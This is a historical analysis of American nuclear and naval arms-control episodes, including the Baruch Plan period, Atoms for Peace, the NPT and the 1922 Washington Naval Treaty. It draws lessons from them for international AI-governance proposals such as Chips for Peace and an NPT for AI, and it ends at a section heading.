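Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made the strongest case for an early approach to the Soviet Union shortly before he retired. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) estimated that the Soviets would need four to twenty years to build a bomb. He thought the timing mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners by then. If the United States negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, they would distrust it more and work harder on their own bomb. He admitted that his approach might help them get one a little sooner. He had earlier discussed with Truman whether the Soviet Union should first have to grant its citizens more freedom, but he now expected such a demand to cause only resentment.

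Stimson wanted Washington to talk to the British and then go directly to Moscow, without a large conference. Under his proposal, the United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound the bombs it had if all three governments agreed not to use a bomb in war without the others' consent.

This freeze would have preserved the American lead, since the United States would have kept its bombs in storage and the Soviet Union would have stopped before it had any. But Stimson was ready to halt production at the start, which Baruch never offered, and to give Moscow a veto over American use of the bomb. He proposed no inspection, however, so neither side could have known whether the other had stopped.

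Patterson, Stimson's successor, agreed with him. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he reasoned that the monopoly would end within twenty years even on the longest estimate, so a policy meant to last had to work without it. The treasury secretary opposed sharing scientific information. In a letter summarised in *Pages 72-75 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he doubted that revealing it would promote peace and cited the Washington disarmament conference of the 1920s as a warning. Some people at the September cabinet meeting thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb itself.

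The Senate was another obstacle. Senator Kenneth McKellar thought it dangerous to give the "formula" to any nation, even Britain or Canada (McKellar, 1945, *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman*). Most voters seem to have felt the same. In polls in September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon. A month later, only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. An administration could please these voters by negotiating but risked angering them by signing anything that gave information away.

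Scientists did a great deal to put international control on the agenda. About thirty of them lobbied in Washington in the last three months of 1945, and Oppenheimer largely drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report. But according to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on getting domestic atomic energy out of military hands than on analysing the plans for international control. They had little influence over Truman, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist".

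Secretary of State Byrnes turned to international control of atomic energy because threats had failed. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he joked to Molotov in September 1945 that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Molotov joked back and conceded nothing. Byrnes then adopted a version of Vannevar Bush's plan and set up a committee under Dean Acheson, partly to keep Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy.

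### What the United States did during the talks

On 1 July 1946, twelve days after Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and on 25 July it exploded another under water. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger role in atomic warfare. The tests are therefore poor evidence of a plan to intimidate Moscow, though a government anxious to reassure the Soviets could have postponed them.

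On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American programme under a civilian commission, as most of the scientists had wanted. The Act restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material or using that material for power, unless the commission cleared the data for publication. Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This wrote the condition from the November 1945 declaration into law and left Congress to decide when it was met. A treaty approved by the Senate would have overridden any conflicting clause, so the Act still left room for an agreement.

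The United States also kept making bombs. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that Groves advised senators to continue until a workable international policy existed, at a cost he put at $500 million a year. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, wanted production to continue even longer. In a letter to Baruch that the State Department later published, he opposed any treaty limiting production until the peace treaties with the wartime enemies were ratified and inspectors had shown in tests that their methods worked. Truman privately refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm against the United States. Baruch had told the UN commission much the same thing in public, so the remark is less a sign of bad faith than it sounds.

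Some officials considered smaller acts of restraint. In November 1945 Groves and Bush suggested that the United States voluntarily ensure that its bomb material could not be used in weapons without a period of preparation. In October 1946 Richard Tolman, a scientist advising Baruch's delegation, wrote a classified analysis of an immediate halt to production. According to Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012), he feared that stopping with great publicity and later restarting would damage international relations, and production continued.

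At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons in war without the other's consent. Washington wanted to end Britain's say over the American bomb, and in December 1947 Britain gave up its right of consent, along with its equal share of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for a promise of technical help with peaceful uses. The Senate had never approved the Quebec agreement, so it had less force than a treaty. But it still restricted the leader's use of its strongest weapon, and the United States negotiated its way out within five years.

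### How strong the monopoly was

The size of the arsenal was so secret that many of the officers planning its use did not know how many bombs there were. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers for every year, but the arsenal was small until 1948 by either count.

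| Year | Bombs, official figure | Total yield in megatons | Bombs, Gartner's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. By official figures, the United States did not have that many until 1950. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs or anywhere to store them. Lilienthal visibly shocked Truman in 1947 by telling him how few bombs the country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which even Senator Brien McMahon, the Atomic Energy Act's main author, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only a few officials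 knew.

The monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive advantage. The United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities but not stopped the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on war plans of the period, think Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year in a general war. The bomb also did not settle the main crisis of the period, the Soviet blockade of the land routes to West Berlin, which began in June 1948. The United States sent three squadrons of B-29 bombers to England within weeks, but the blockade lasted until May 1949.

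The stockpile was growing fast, however. It nearly quadrupled in 1948 and more than tripled in 1949. If the first Soviet test had come in 1953, the date the CIA thought most probable, the United States might by then have had several hundred or even a thousand bombs while the Soviets had none, a lead that could have been decisive. The actual American stockpile in 1953 was 1,169, though the Soviet test had by then given Washington a reason to build faster.

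### Proposals to attack first

Several people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war. Someone who heard him speak remembered him arguing that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb would eventually lead to a war far worse than an attack to stop it from doing so.

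The Truman administration had practical reasons to reject a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, and the army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months. Planners had few bombs and poor intelligence about where to drop them, since Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered. A limited strike would probably have started a general war. Many officials also thought that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without war.

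Overconfidence made an agreement seem less urgent, but it probably also helped to prevent an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials were less drawn to war because they thought the Soviet bomb was still far off.

### Was the offer sincere?

If the offer was sincere, it failed mainly because of the Soviet Union. The consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report seem to have believed their plan could work, and there is good evidence that Stalin would have refused any version of it. He fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which equally supports the opposite reading.

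On that reading, Washington made an offer it expected Moscow to refuse. The historian Shane Maddock calls the Baruch Plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe give a milder account, in which Baruch's team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one, because failure would leave the country dominant for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko as saying that American officials wanted Moscow blamed if the talks failed.

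Truman had heard the main Soviet objection from his own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. In July 1946 Wallace sent him a long letter against an arms race, which History Matters (1946) reproduces. Wallace complained that the plan asked the Soviets to reveal the state of their research and the size of their uranium reserves, and so give up their only two bargaining advantages, before the United States decided whether to continue. Truman did not change the plan.

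None of this shows that Truman meant to deceive anyone from the start. Craig and Radchenko think he began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Bernstein (1975) finds that it was Roosevelt who decided to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on confusion than on any settled aim, and the records contain plenty of it. In *Letter from Harry S. Truman to James Byrnes* (1946), Truman complained that he had been "completely in the dark" about the Moscow conference that agreed to set up the UN commission. He chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Bush wrote to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".

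Bush, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants and Baruch disagreed about a great deal, but they all put the surrender of American bombs at or near the end of the plan. Muddle does not explain why every version kept that order, though it does explain why the plan kept changing hands. Stimson had been willing to stop production at the outset, and he left office before the talks began. Many American officials may sincerely have wanted the finished plan, but almost none would accept a period in which the United States had stopped making bombs and still could not be sure what the Soviets were doing.

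### After the Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stimson's memorandum and at the bottom of his range. Leahy had expected the monopoly to help the United States negotiate, and Groves had expected it to last. When it ended, Washington had 170 bombs but no agreement. Stimson's approach might also have failed, since Stalin could have accepted an uninspected freeze and continued in secret, but waiting had not brought the United States better terms.

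American officials were no more willing to accept limits after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze of the State Department had written the resulting report, NSC 68, by April. According to *American Foreign Relations*, NSC 68 discouraged negotiations on atomic control because an agreement would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union. Groves had also seen little need for limits earlier, while the American lead looked secure. The case for war also gained ground. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about a preventive attack, a subject it described as almost forbidden until then. By 1952 the United States had 841 atomic bombs, and that November it tested its first hydrogen device.

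## Atoms for Peace: sharing benefits instead of accepting limits

In December 1953, four years after the first Soviet atomic test, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States help other countries use atomic energy for electricity, medicine and farming, and that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency. He did not offer to stop making bombs. Later nuclear agreements kept much of this pattern, and several proposals for AI now borrow from it.

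### A bank for uranium

In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the United States had set off 42 test explosions and that its stockpile had far more explosive power than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War combined. He admitted that even a vast superiority could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material (which sustains a chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would guard this material and allocate it to peaceful uses.

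The first contributions to the pool would be small, and governments would settle the ratios in private. Eisenhower saw a great virtue in the plan because it could begin without agreement on a worldwide inspection system. He hoped the pool would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. That could happen only if countries contributed material faster than they produced it, and he proposed no ceiling on production or on weapons.

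Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, explained this twenty days later in a secret memorandum, *Atomic Control Plan*. He wrote that the pool "need not affect in any way the production of atomic materials" (Bowie, 1953). Governments could create it without stopping or inspecting any plant, and it might hold only a very small part of their material. He added that states with large stockpiles would worry less about somebody seizing the pool. So the plan was easier to accept than the Baruch Plan largely because it would change little.

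### What the planners wanted

By 1953 American planners measured the Soviet threat by the number of bombs needed for a knockout blow. NSC 68, the strategy review of 1950, assumed that Moscow would attack once it could destroy the hundred largest American cities. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), American intelligence expected about half of Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so Moscow would need 200, which it was expected to have by mid-1954. In January 1953 a panel under Oppenheimer thought that the Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs or as many as 15,000 to ruin the American economy for good.

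Eisenhower thought of the fuel bank in August 1953, the same month the Soviets tested a bomb about twenty times as powerful as their first. The United States had far more fissile material and more plants, so it could match Soviet contributions and be weakened less. As an invented example, suppose the United States had enough material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union had enough for 200. If each gave up 100 bombs' worth, the United States would have enough left for 900 and the Soviet Union enough for 100, so the American advantage would grow from 5:1 to 9:1. An equal rule can therefore widen a lead. Eisenhower's staff understood this and called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor".

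Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. In *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) thought the idea deserved study but was impractical while Washington knew so little about Soviet stocks. He also warned that a bank wouldn't delay a Soviet knockout blow for long, because hydrogen bombs need much less fissile material than fission bombs for the same yield. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019) reports that Strauss said he did not oppose the proposal but that it would not soon take precedence over weapons.

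Propaganda was a motive from the start. C.D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, led the work on the speeches that preceded the proposal, and the White House expected poorer countries to blame Moscow if it turned the offer down. The Soviet Union would also soon be able to offer civilian nuclear help of its own. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* gives this as a main reason Eisenhower abandoned Truman's policy of secrecy. On that account, the United States was sharing an advantage it expected to lose anyway.

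In a secret progress report, the State Department and AEC (1957) listed the programme's objectives: to keep American leadership in civilian atomic energy, develop it quickly in friendly countries, strengthen the "free world", forestall the Soviets, secure foreign uranium and prevent diversion to weapons. None concerned the size of the American arsenal, though the two agencies did hope that cooperation would make an eventual agreement with Moscow easier. Eisenhower seems to have wanted more than propaganda. In a memorandum of 31 December 1953, described by the Eisenhower Foundation, he warned that the American lead in weapons should not by itself determine policy, and asked his senior advisers to think harder about the danger of surprise attack.

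### The arsenal in the same years

During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from about a thousand weapons to more than 20,000. The military strategy he approved in October 1953, six weeks before the speech, relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union at less cost than large armies. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never made the joint contributions he had proposed.

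Washington promised the new agency 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors today use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what a country needs for one bomb. Even if the whole gift had been pure uranium-235, it would have been enough for only about 200 bombs. The American stockpile was growing by an average of about 200 weapons a month, so the gift was equal to roughly a month of growth.

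### How the bargain became law

Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954 to let American companies export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. By early 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 bilateral agreements.

In talks in March 1954, the Soviets had already asked how Washington could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries build reactors, since every power reactor makes plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Eisenhower and Strauss had thought about protecting the material in the bank but overlooked the plutonium the reactors would produce. Bowie's staff suggested that the agency itself run the plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed in 1946. In 1956 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, tried a weaker version, in which countries would hand over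 their spent fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and others objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way.

According to NuclearPolicy101, one reason for the retreat was that Washington cared more about stopping the Soviet Union from getting hundreds more bombs than about stopping a new country from getting its first few. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 showed that, even under strict inspection, as much as 10% of a plant's fuel production could go missing from the accounts, and that inspectors would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened.

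The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in July 1957. It lets the agency inspect projects it assists, bilateral deals if the parties ask, and any other activity a state volunteers. A country that accepts the agency's help promises not to use it for military purposes, but the country that supplies the help makes no such promise about its own plants. The United States, with the Senate's consent, thus joined a binding treaty that did not restrict its weapons programme.

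Ten years later, Washington and Moscow were negotiating a treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their industries and expose their trade secrets, while American companies would face neither problem. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection too, except those with direct significance for national security. The agreement that carried out his promise came into force in 1980. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible plants, the agency chooses which to inspect, and the United States can remove a plant from the list. The other recognised nuclear powers later made similar voluntary arrangements.

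Under Johnson's offer, the United States would share some of the nuisance of inspection, but not the ban on making bombs that inspection was meant to enforce. Uranium missing from a German power station would be evidence of a possible secret bomb programme, whereas uranium missing from an American one would reveal little, because the United States was already making bombs lawfully elsewhere.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, wrote the inequality into law. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other state that joins gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection. In return, Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good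 faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical target and provides for no inspectors. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but each nuclear power could still claim that it was trying to do so.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did limit the United States in one way, by barring nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. Washington had been considering a nuclear-armed fleet crewed jointly by several NATO countries. It dropped the plan, to which Moscow strongly objected. This was a real concession, but it concerned who would control American weapons, not how many there would be.

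### Did sharing buy restraint?

India was among the programme's largest beneficiaries. Between 1954 and 1974 it received more than $93 million in American loans and grants, about three quarters of it for a power station at Tarapur. In February 1955 the AEC also sold India ten tons of heavy water to slow neutrons in a research reactor that Canada was supplying. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor.

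In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's advisory committee, warned a State Department official that without effective controls a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's programme, called the proposed safeguards on a power reactor "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". Washington insisted on safeguards for that sale, but it was eager to keep India out of the Soviet camp and enforced its rules loosely elsewhere.

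India never joined the NPT, and it got the reactor and the heavy water before the treaty existed. Its nuclear test therefore shows the danger of giving benefits before asking for restrictions. The test is weaker evidence against a bargain in which recipients accept full inspection before they get anything.

According to the Arms Control Association, the safeguards and norms that began with Atoms for Peace helped to detect and stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Sharing was not the only cause, since Taiwan and South Korea depended on American military protection and Washington put heavy pressure on both. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, whereas only ten states have ever built the weapons. Alliances and the cost of a bomb programme may explain as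 much of the difference as the supply of civilian reactors.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested statistically whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely, a question single cases cannot settle. His paper *Spreading Temptation* (2009) compares countries using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that this happens because civilian aid lowers the cost of a bomb programme and makes leaders more confident that it will work.

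Several scholars, including Christoph Bluth and Matthew Kroenig, disputed Fuhrmann's finding in the same journal in 2010. Kroenig's research attributes the danger to a narrower group of transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants and bomb designs. The causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. Bhabha wanted reactors without any American persuasion. Nicholas Miller later found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann's result is good evidence that civilian help makes a bomb easier to build, but it is less clear that such help often makes governments want one.

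### The same bargain for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI with three commitments. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI to common safety standards. Those that gain most would share the benefits, for example through cash or cheap access to models or computing power. All members would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from non-members. The United States and its allies could enforce this exclusion because they control most of the chip supply chain.

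This proposal would demand much more of the leader than Atoms for Peace did, because the leader would also have to regulate AI at home. If the standards prohibited a dangerous system, American companies could not deploy it either. But each government would write and enforce its own rules, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. O'Keefe concedes that governments may regulate their national champions leniently and may be even less willing to restrict systems they build for themselves. If American military AI were exempt, the arrangement would resemble Johnson's 1967 offer, with civilian facilities open to inspection and the most powerful ones closed.

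Members that cheat are expelled and then lose access to advanced hardware and software. That penalty would hurt most members far more than the United States. The allies that supply chips and chipmaking machines have some leverage, but they would have to be willing to use it against the country that protects them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes several institutions, including an NPT for AI that would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. It also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a US-led partnership. The United States would then give up sole control of its most advanced projects, a step Eisenhower never contemplated for nuclear bombs.

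Actual American policy has required less of the supplier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Biden administration rule that divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that could not buy advanced American chips, and a large group in between. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. In July the president ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, with government help in financing them. The order's stated purpose was to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on rivals' technology. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, likewise argues that the United States must get its AI adopted across the "free world" to win the race. Officials listed similar aims for Atoms for Peace in 1957.

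Access to chips has diplomatic value. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar, which have no formal diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). A government that will join such a framework to get chips might also accept safety rules in exchange for them. But this is little evidence of what Washington would accept in return.

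| Arrangement | What recipients get | What recipients accept | What the supplier gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's pool | Nuclear fuel and know-how | Peaceful use only | Some bomb material, in an amount still to be negotiated |
| NPT | Civilian nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons, and inspection | The right to transfer weapons, plus a duty to negotiate on disarmament |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | AI access, computing power or money | Safety rules and a ban on supplying outsiders | Freedom to leave its own frontier AI unregulated, and a share of the gains |
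| NPT for AI, with an allied project | Advanced chips | Certified regulation | Sales to uncertified states, and sole control of the largest training runs |
| American export programme | Chips, models and applications | American conditions of sale | No freedom to develop its own AI |

Canada could not take back the plutonium from the Indian reactor, but a company that runs an AI model in its own data centre can cut off a customer in minutes. O'Keefe worries about states that leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights (the numbers that encode a trained system). Remote access avoids most of that risk, but it makes the recipient dependent on the supplier. In 1957 American officials noticed that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to rely on the United States and were planning nuclear supplies of their own. Governments that fear losing access to American AI have the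 same reason to build or buy alternatives.

### A first step or a substitute?

The best argument that sharing leads to restraint is that it created institutions which later agreements needed. Washington and Moscow could not agree on disarmament in the 1950s, but they agreed on the IAEA's statute, which rested largely on American drafts. When diplomats negotiated the NPT, they already had an agency with inspectors. Eisenhower followed his 1953 speech with a proposal that both countries stop producing fissile material for weapons, and the agency might eventually have verified that halt. Johnson's offer put foreign inspectors into some American plants, which Congress would hardly have considered in 1946.

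Yet the 1957 progress report also contains the best evidence that sharing replaced restraint. The State Department and AEC credited Atoms for Peace with making the American position on nuclear weapons, especially testing, more acceptable abroad during three years of intense criticism. They called this a substantial achievement, though they could not measure it. If they were right, the reactors and training courses eased some of the pressure that might have moved the United States towards limits. Oppenheimer, who had worked harder than most for international control, dismissed the programme's link to disarmament as sentimental.

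Nobody can show that the United States would have accepted limits without Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union was still refusing intrusive inspection, and American leaders wanted more bombs for reasons that had little to do with reactors. But more than eighteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the first agreement that capped any American nuclear missiles. Sharing nuclear technology restricted the recipients more than the United States, and the limits the United States later accepted had other causes.

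The order of the promises made this worse, because countries that joined the NPT gave up nuclear weapons at once, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate without a deadline. The treaty's members could have revisited the exchange in 1995, when they had to decide how long to extend the treaty. They extended it indefinitely and so gave up the threat of letting it lapse. A country asked to regulate its AI in return for chips could demand a deadline for the supplier's own obligations and the right to suspend its part of the deal if the supplier missed it.

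## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: a rising leader that accepted a ceiling

In November 1921, the United States offered to scrap most of the battle fleet it was building to match or overtake the Royal Navy. Britain and Japan accepted, the Senate consented, and the limit stayed in force until the end of 1936. This is the best historical evidence against the view that a leader will refuse equal rules. Its strength depends on how far ahead the United States really was and whether Congress would have kept funding the ships.

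### Three fleets in 1921

Navies measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. In 1916 Congress authorised 16 of them as part of a plan for 156 new vessels, which was meant to give the United States a navy as strong as any other. By the autumn of 1921 the shipyards had finished one. The historian Thomas Buckley, in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), puts the other 15 at between 4% and 86% complete. Together these ships would have given the United States the most modern and powerful battle fleet in the world.

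Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had more capital ships than anyone else, but it had cancelled three after the war, hoping that the United States would slow down in return. The Americans kept building, and by early 1921 British ministers had reluctantly decided to resume building too. They expected to need eight to twelve new ships.

Buckley cites an estimate that, if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their building programmes, their tonnages in 1928 would have been in the ratio 10:11:9. The American ships would have been newer, but the United States would have had to build still more to gain a clear lead in tonnage. The British Admiralty projected that the United States could win such a race.

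### The offer and the treaty

Naval leaders in all three countries expected any agreement to let the United States finish much of its programme. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised them when he opened the conference in Washington on 12 November. He proposed that everyone stop building capital ships at once, start none for ten years and scrap many of the old ones. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) lists what each country would give up.

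| | New ships | Tons | Old ships | Tons | Total tons given up | Ships kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 | 10 |

The United States would give up more than half of all the new tonnage, including ships on which it had already spent over $330 million. Britain had not begun building its four new ships and had already scrapped some of the nineteen old ones.

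The final treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, was a little looser. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it had hurried to finish. In exchange, the United States completed two of its fifteen ships and Britain built two new ones. The Americans converted two more of the fifteen into aircraft carriers and gave up the other eleven. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures give the ratio 5:5:3.

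The treaty set equal limits for the United States and Britain, although Britain would keep slightly more tonnage until both countries had replaced their older ships. It also preserved an American lead over Japan.

### Why Washington made the offer

Buckley thinks Congress might well have refused to finish the ships, let alone pay for the smaller vessels needed to accompany them. The votes of 1921 are less clear, because Congress kept funding the navy while asking for talks on naval cuts. In April the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to hold up the programme until President Warren Harding had called a conference. It then passed a $396 million naval bill by 217 votes to 15, according to Papers Past (1921). In May the Senate unanimously adopted an amendment by Senator William Borah asking Harding to invite Britain and Japan to discuss naval cuts. The House agreed to it by 330 votes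 to 4, according to another dispatch in Papers Past. On 6 July the Senate approved the final bill by 43 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*.

Voters were asking for the same thing. The Congressional Record (1921) lists a resolution from a women's club in Williston, North Dakota, opposing any further increase in military and naval spending and supporting a disarmament conference. A church men's club in Connecticut wanted "real disarmament". Buckley judges that most of the public cared more about lower taxes than about preventing war, and fewer battleships would please both groups.

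Harding had campaigned for a big navy and still wanted one. In October 1921 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, wrote in his diary that the president felt strongly about having the six battle cruisers built. Lodge was sure that neither Britain nor Japan would accept the American offer, and he wanted them to take the blame for the failure. Harding told a journalist that if the other powers would not agree and "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". A refusal would have helped him persuade Congress to fund the ships. Like the Baruch Plan, this was an offer that some of its sponsors expected the other side to reject. But Britain and Japan accepted this one, and the Americans had to scrap their ships.

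The United States also wanted to end the 1902 alliance between Britain and Japan, which was due for renewal. Buckley says that American officials believed Japan used the alliance to expand in Asia with British support, though they did not fear war with Britain. The Harding administration made ending the alliance a condition of the naval treaty. A separate Four-Power Treaty replaced the alliance with a promise to consult, and Lodge had the Senate vote on that treaty first. Building more battleships would probably have pushed Britain and Japan closer together.

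There is less evidence that American leaders feared the naval race itself. Edward House, an adviser to Harding's predecessor, warned in 1919 that a naval rivalry would put Britain and the United States where Britain and Germany had been before the war. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, agreed, and the comparison seems to have worried the British government more than the American one.

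### Why Britain and Japan accepted

Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt and was trying to cut spending. Admiral John Jellicoe had recommended a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships, which would have cost £14 million a year just to operate. Lloyd George told friends he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas, and according to John Maurer, an editor of *The Washington Conference*, he meant it. But parity would save Britain from a naval race it would probably lose, and the treaty left the country free to build as many cruisers as it liked.

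The Japanese navy was divided. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led the delegation and thought that continuing the arms race would ruin Japan. He decided almost at once to accept 60% of the American tonnage. His chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, insisted on 70%. At the treaty's ceilings the difference was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half large battleships, but both navies considered it very important. The historian Sadao Asada explains that Japanese planners had learned from intelligence reports that the American navy wanted at least 1.5 times Japan's strength before it advanced across the Pacific. A ratio of 10:7 would hold the American navy below that threshold, at 1.43 times, while 10:6 would put it above, at 1.67 times.

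American codebreakers helped to settle the 5:5:3 ratio. On 2 December Herbert Yardley's secret bureau in New York read a telegram from Tokyo that allowed the Japanese delegates to accept it if pressed. Hughes now had only to keep pressing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, and Japan agreed about a week later. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) is more cautious. It describes the decrypts as of mixed importance, since some arrived late and repeated newspaper reports, but accepts that they helped to move Japan to its minimum position. Kato Tomosaburo was ready to accept 60% anyway, so the telegram probably did more to spare Hughes a concession on tonnage than to save the conference. Hughes still had to make a concession on bases.

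### Why battleships were easy to limit

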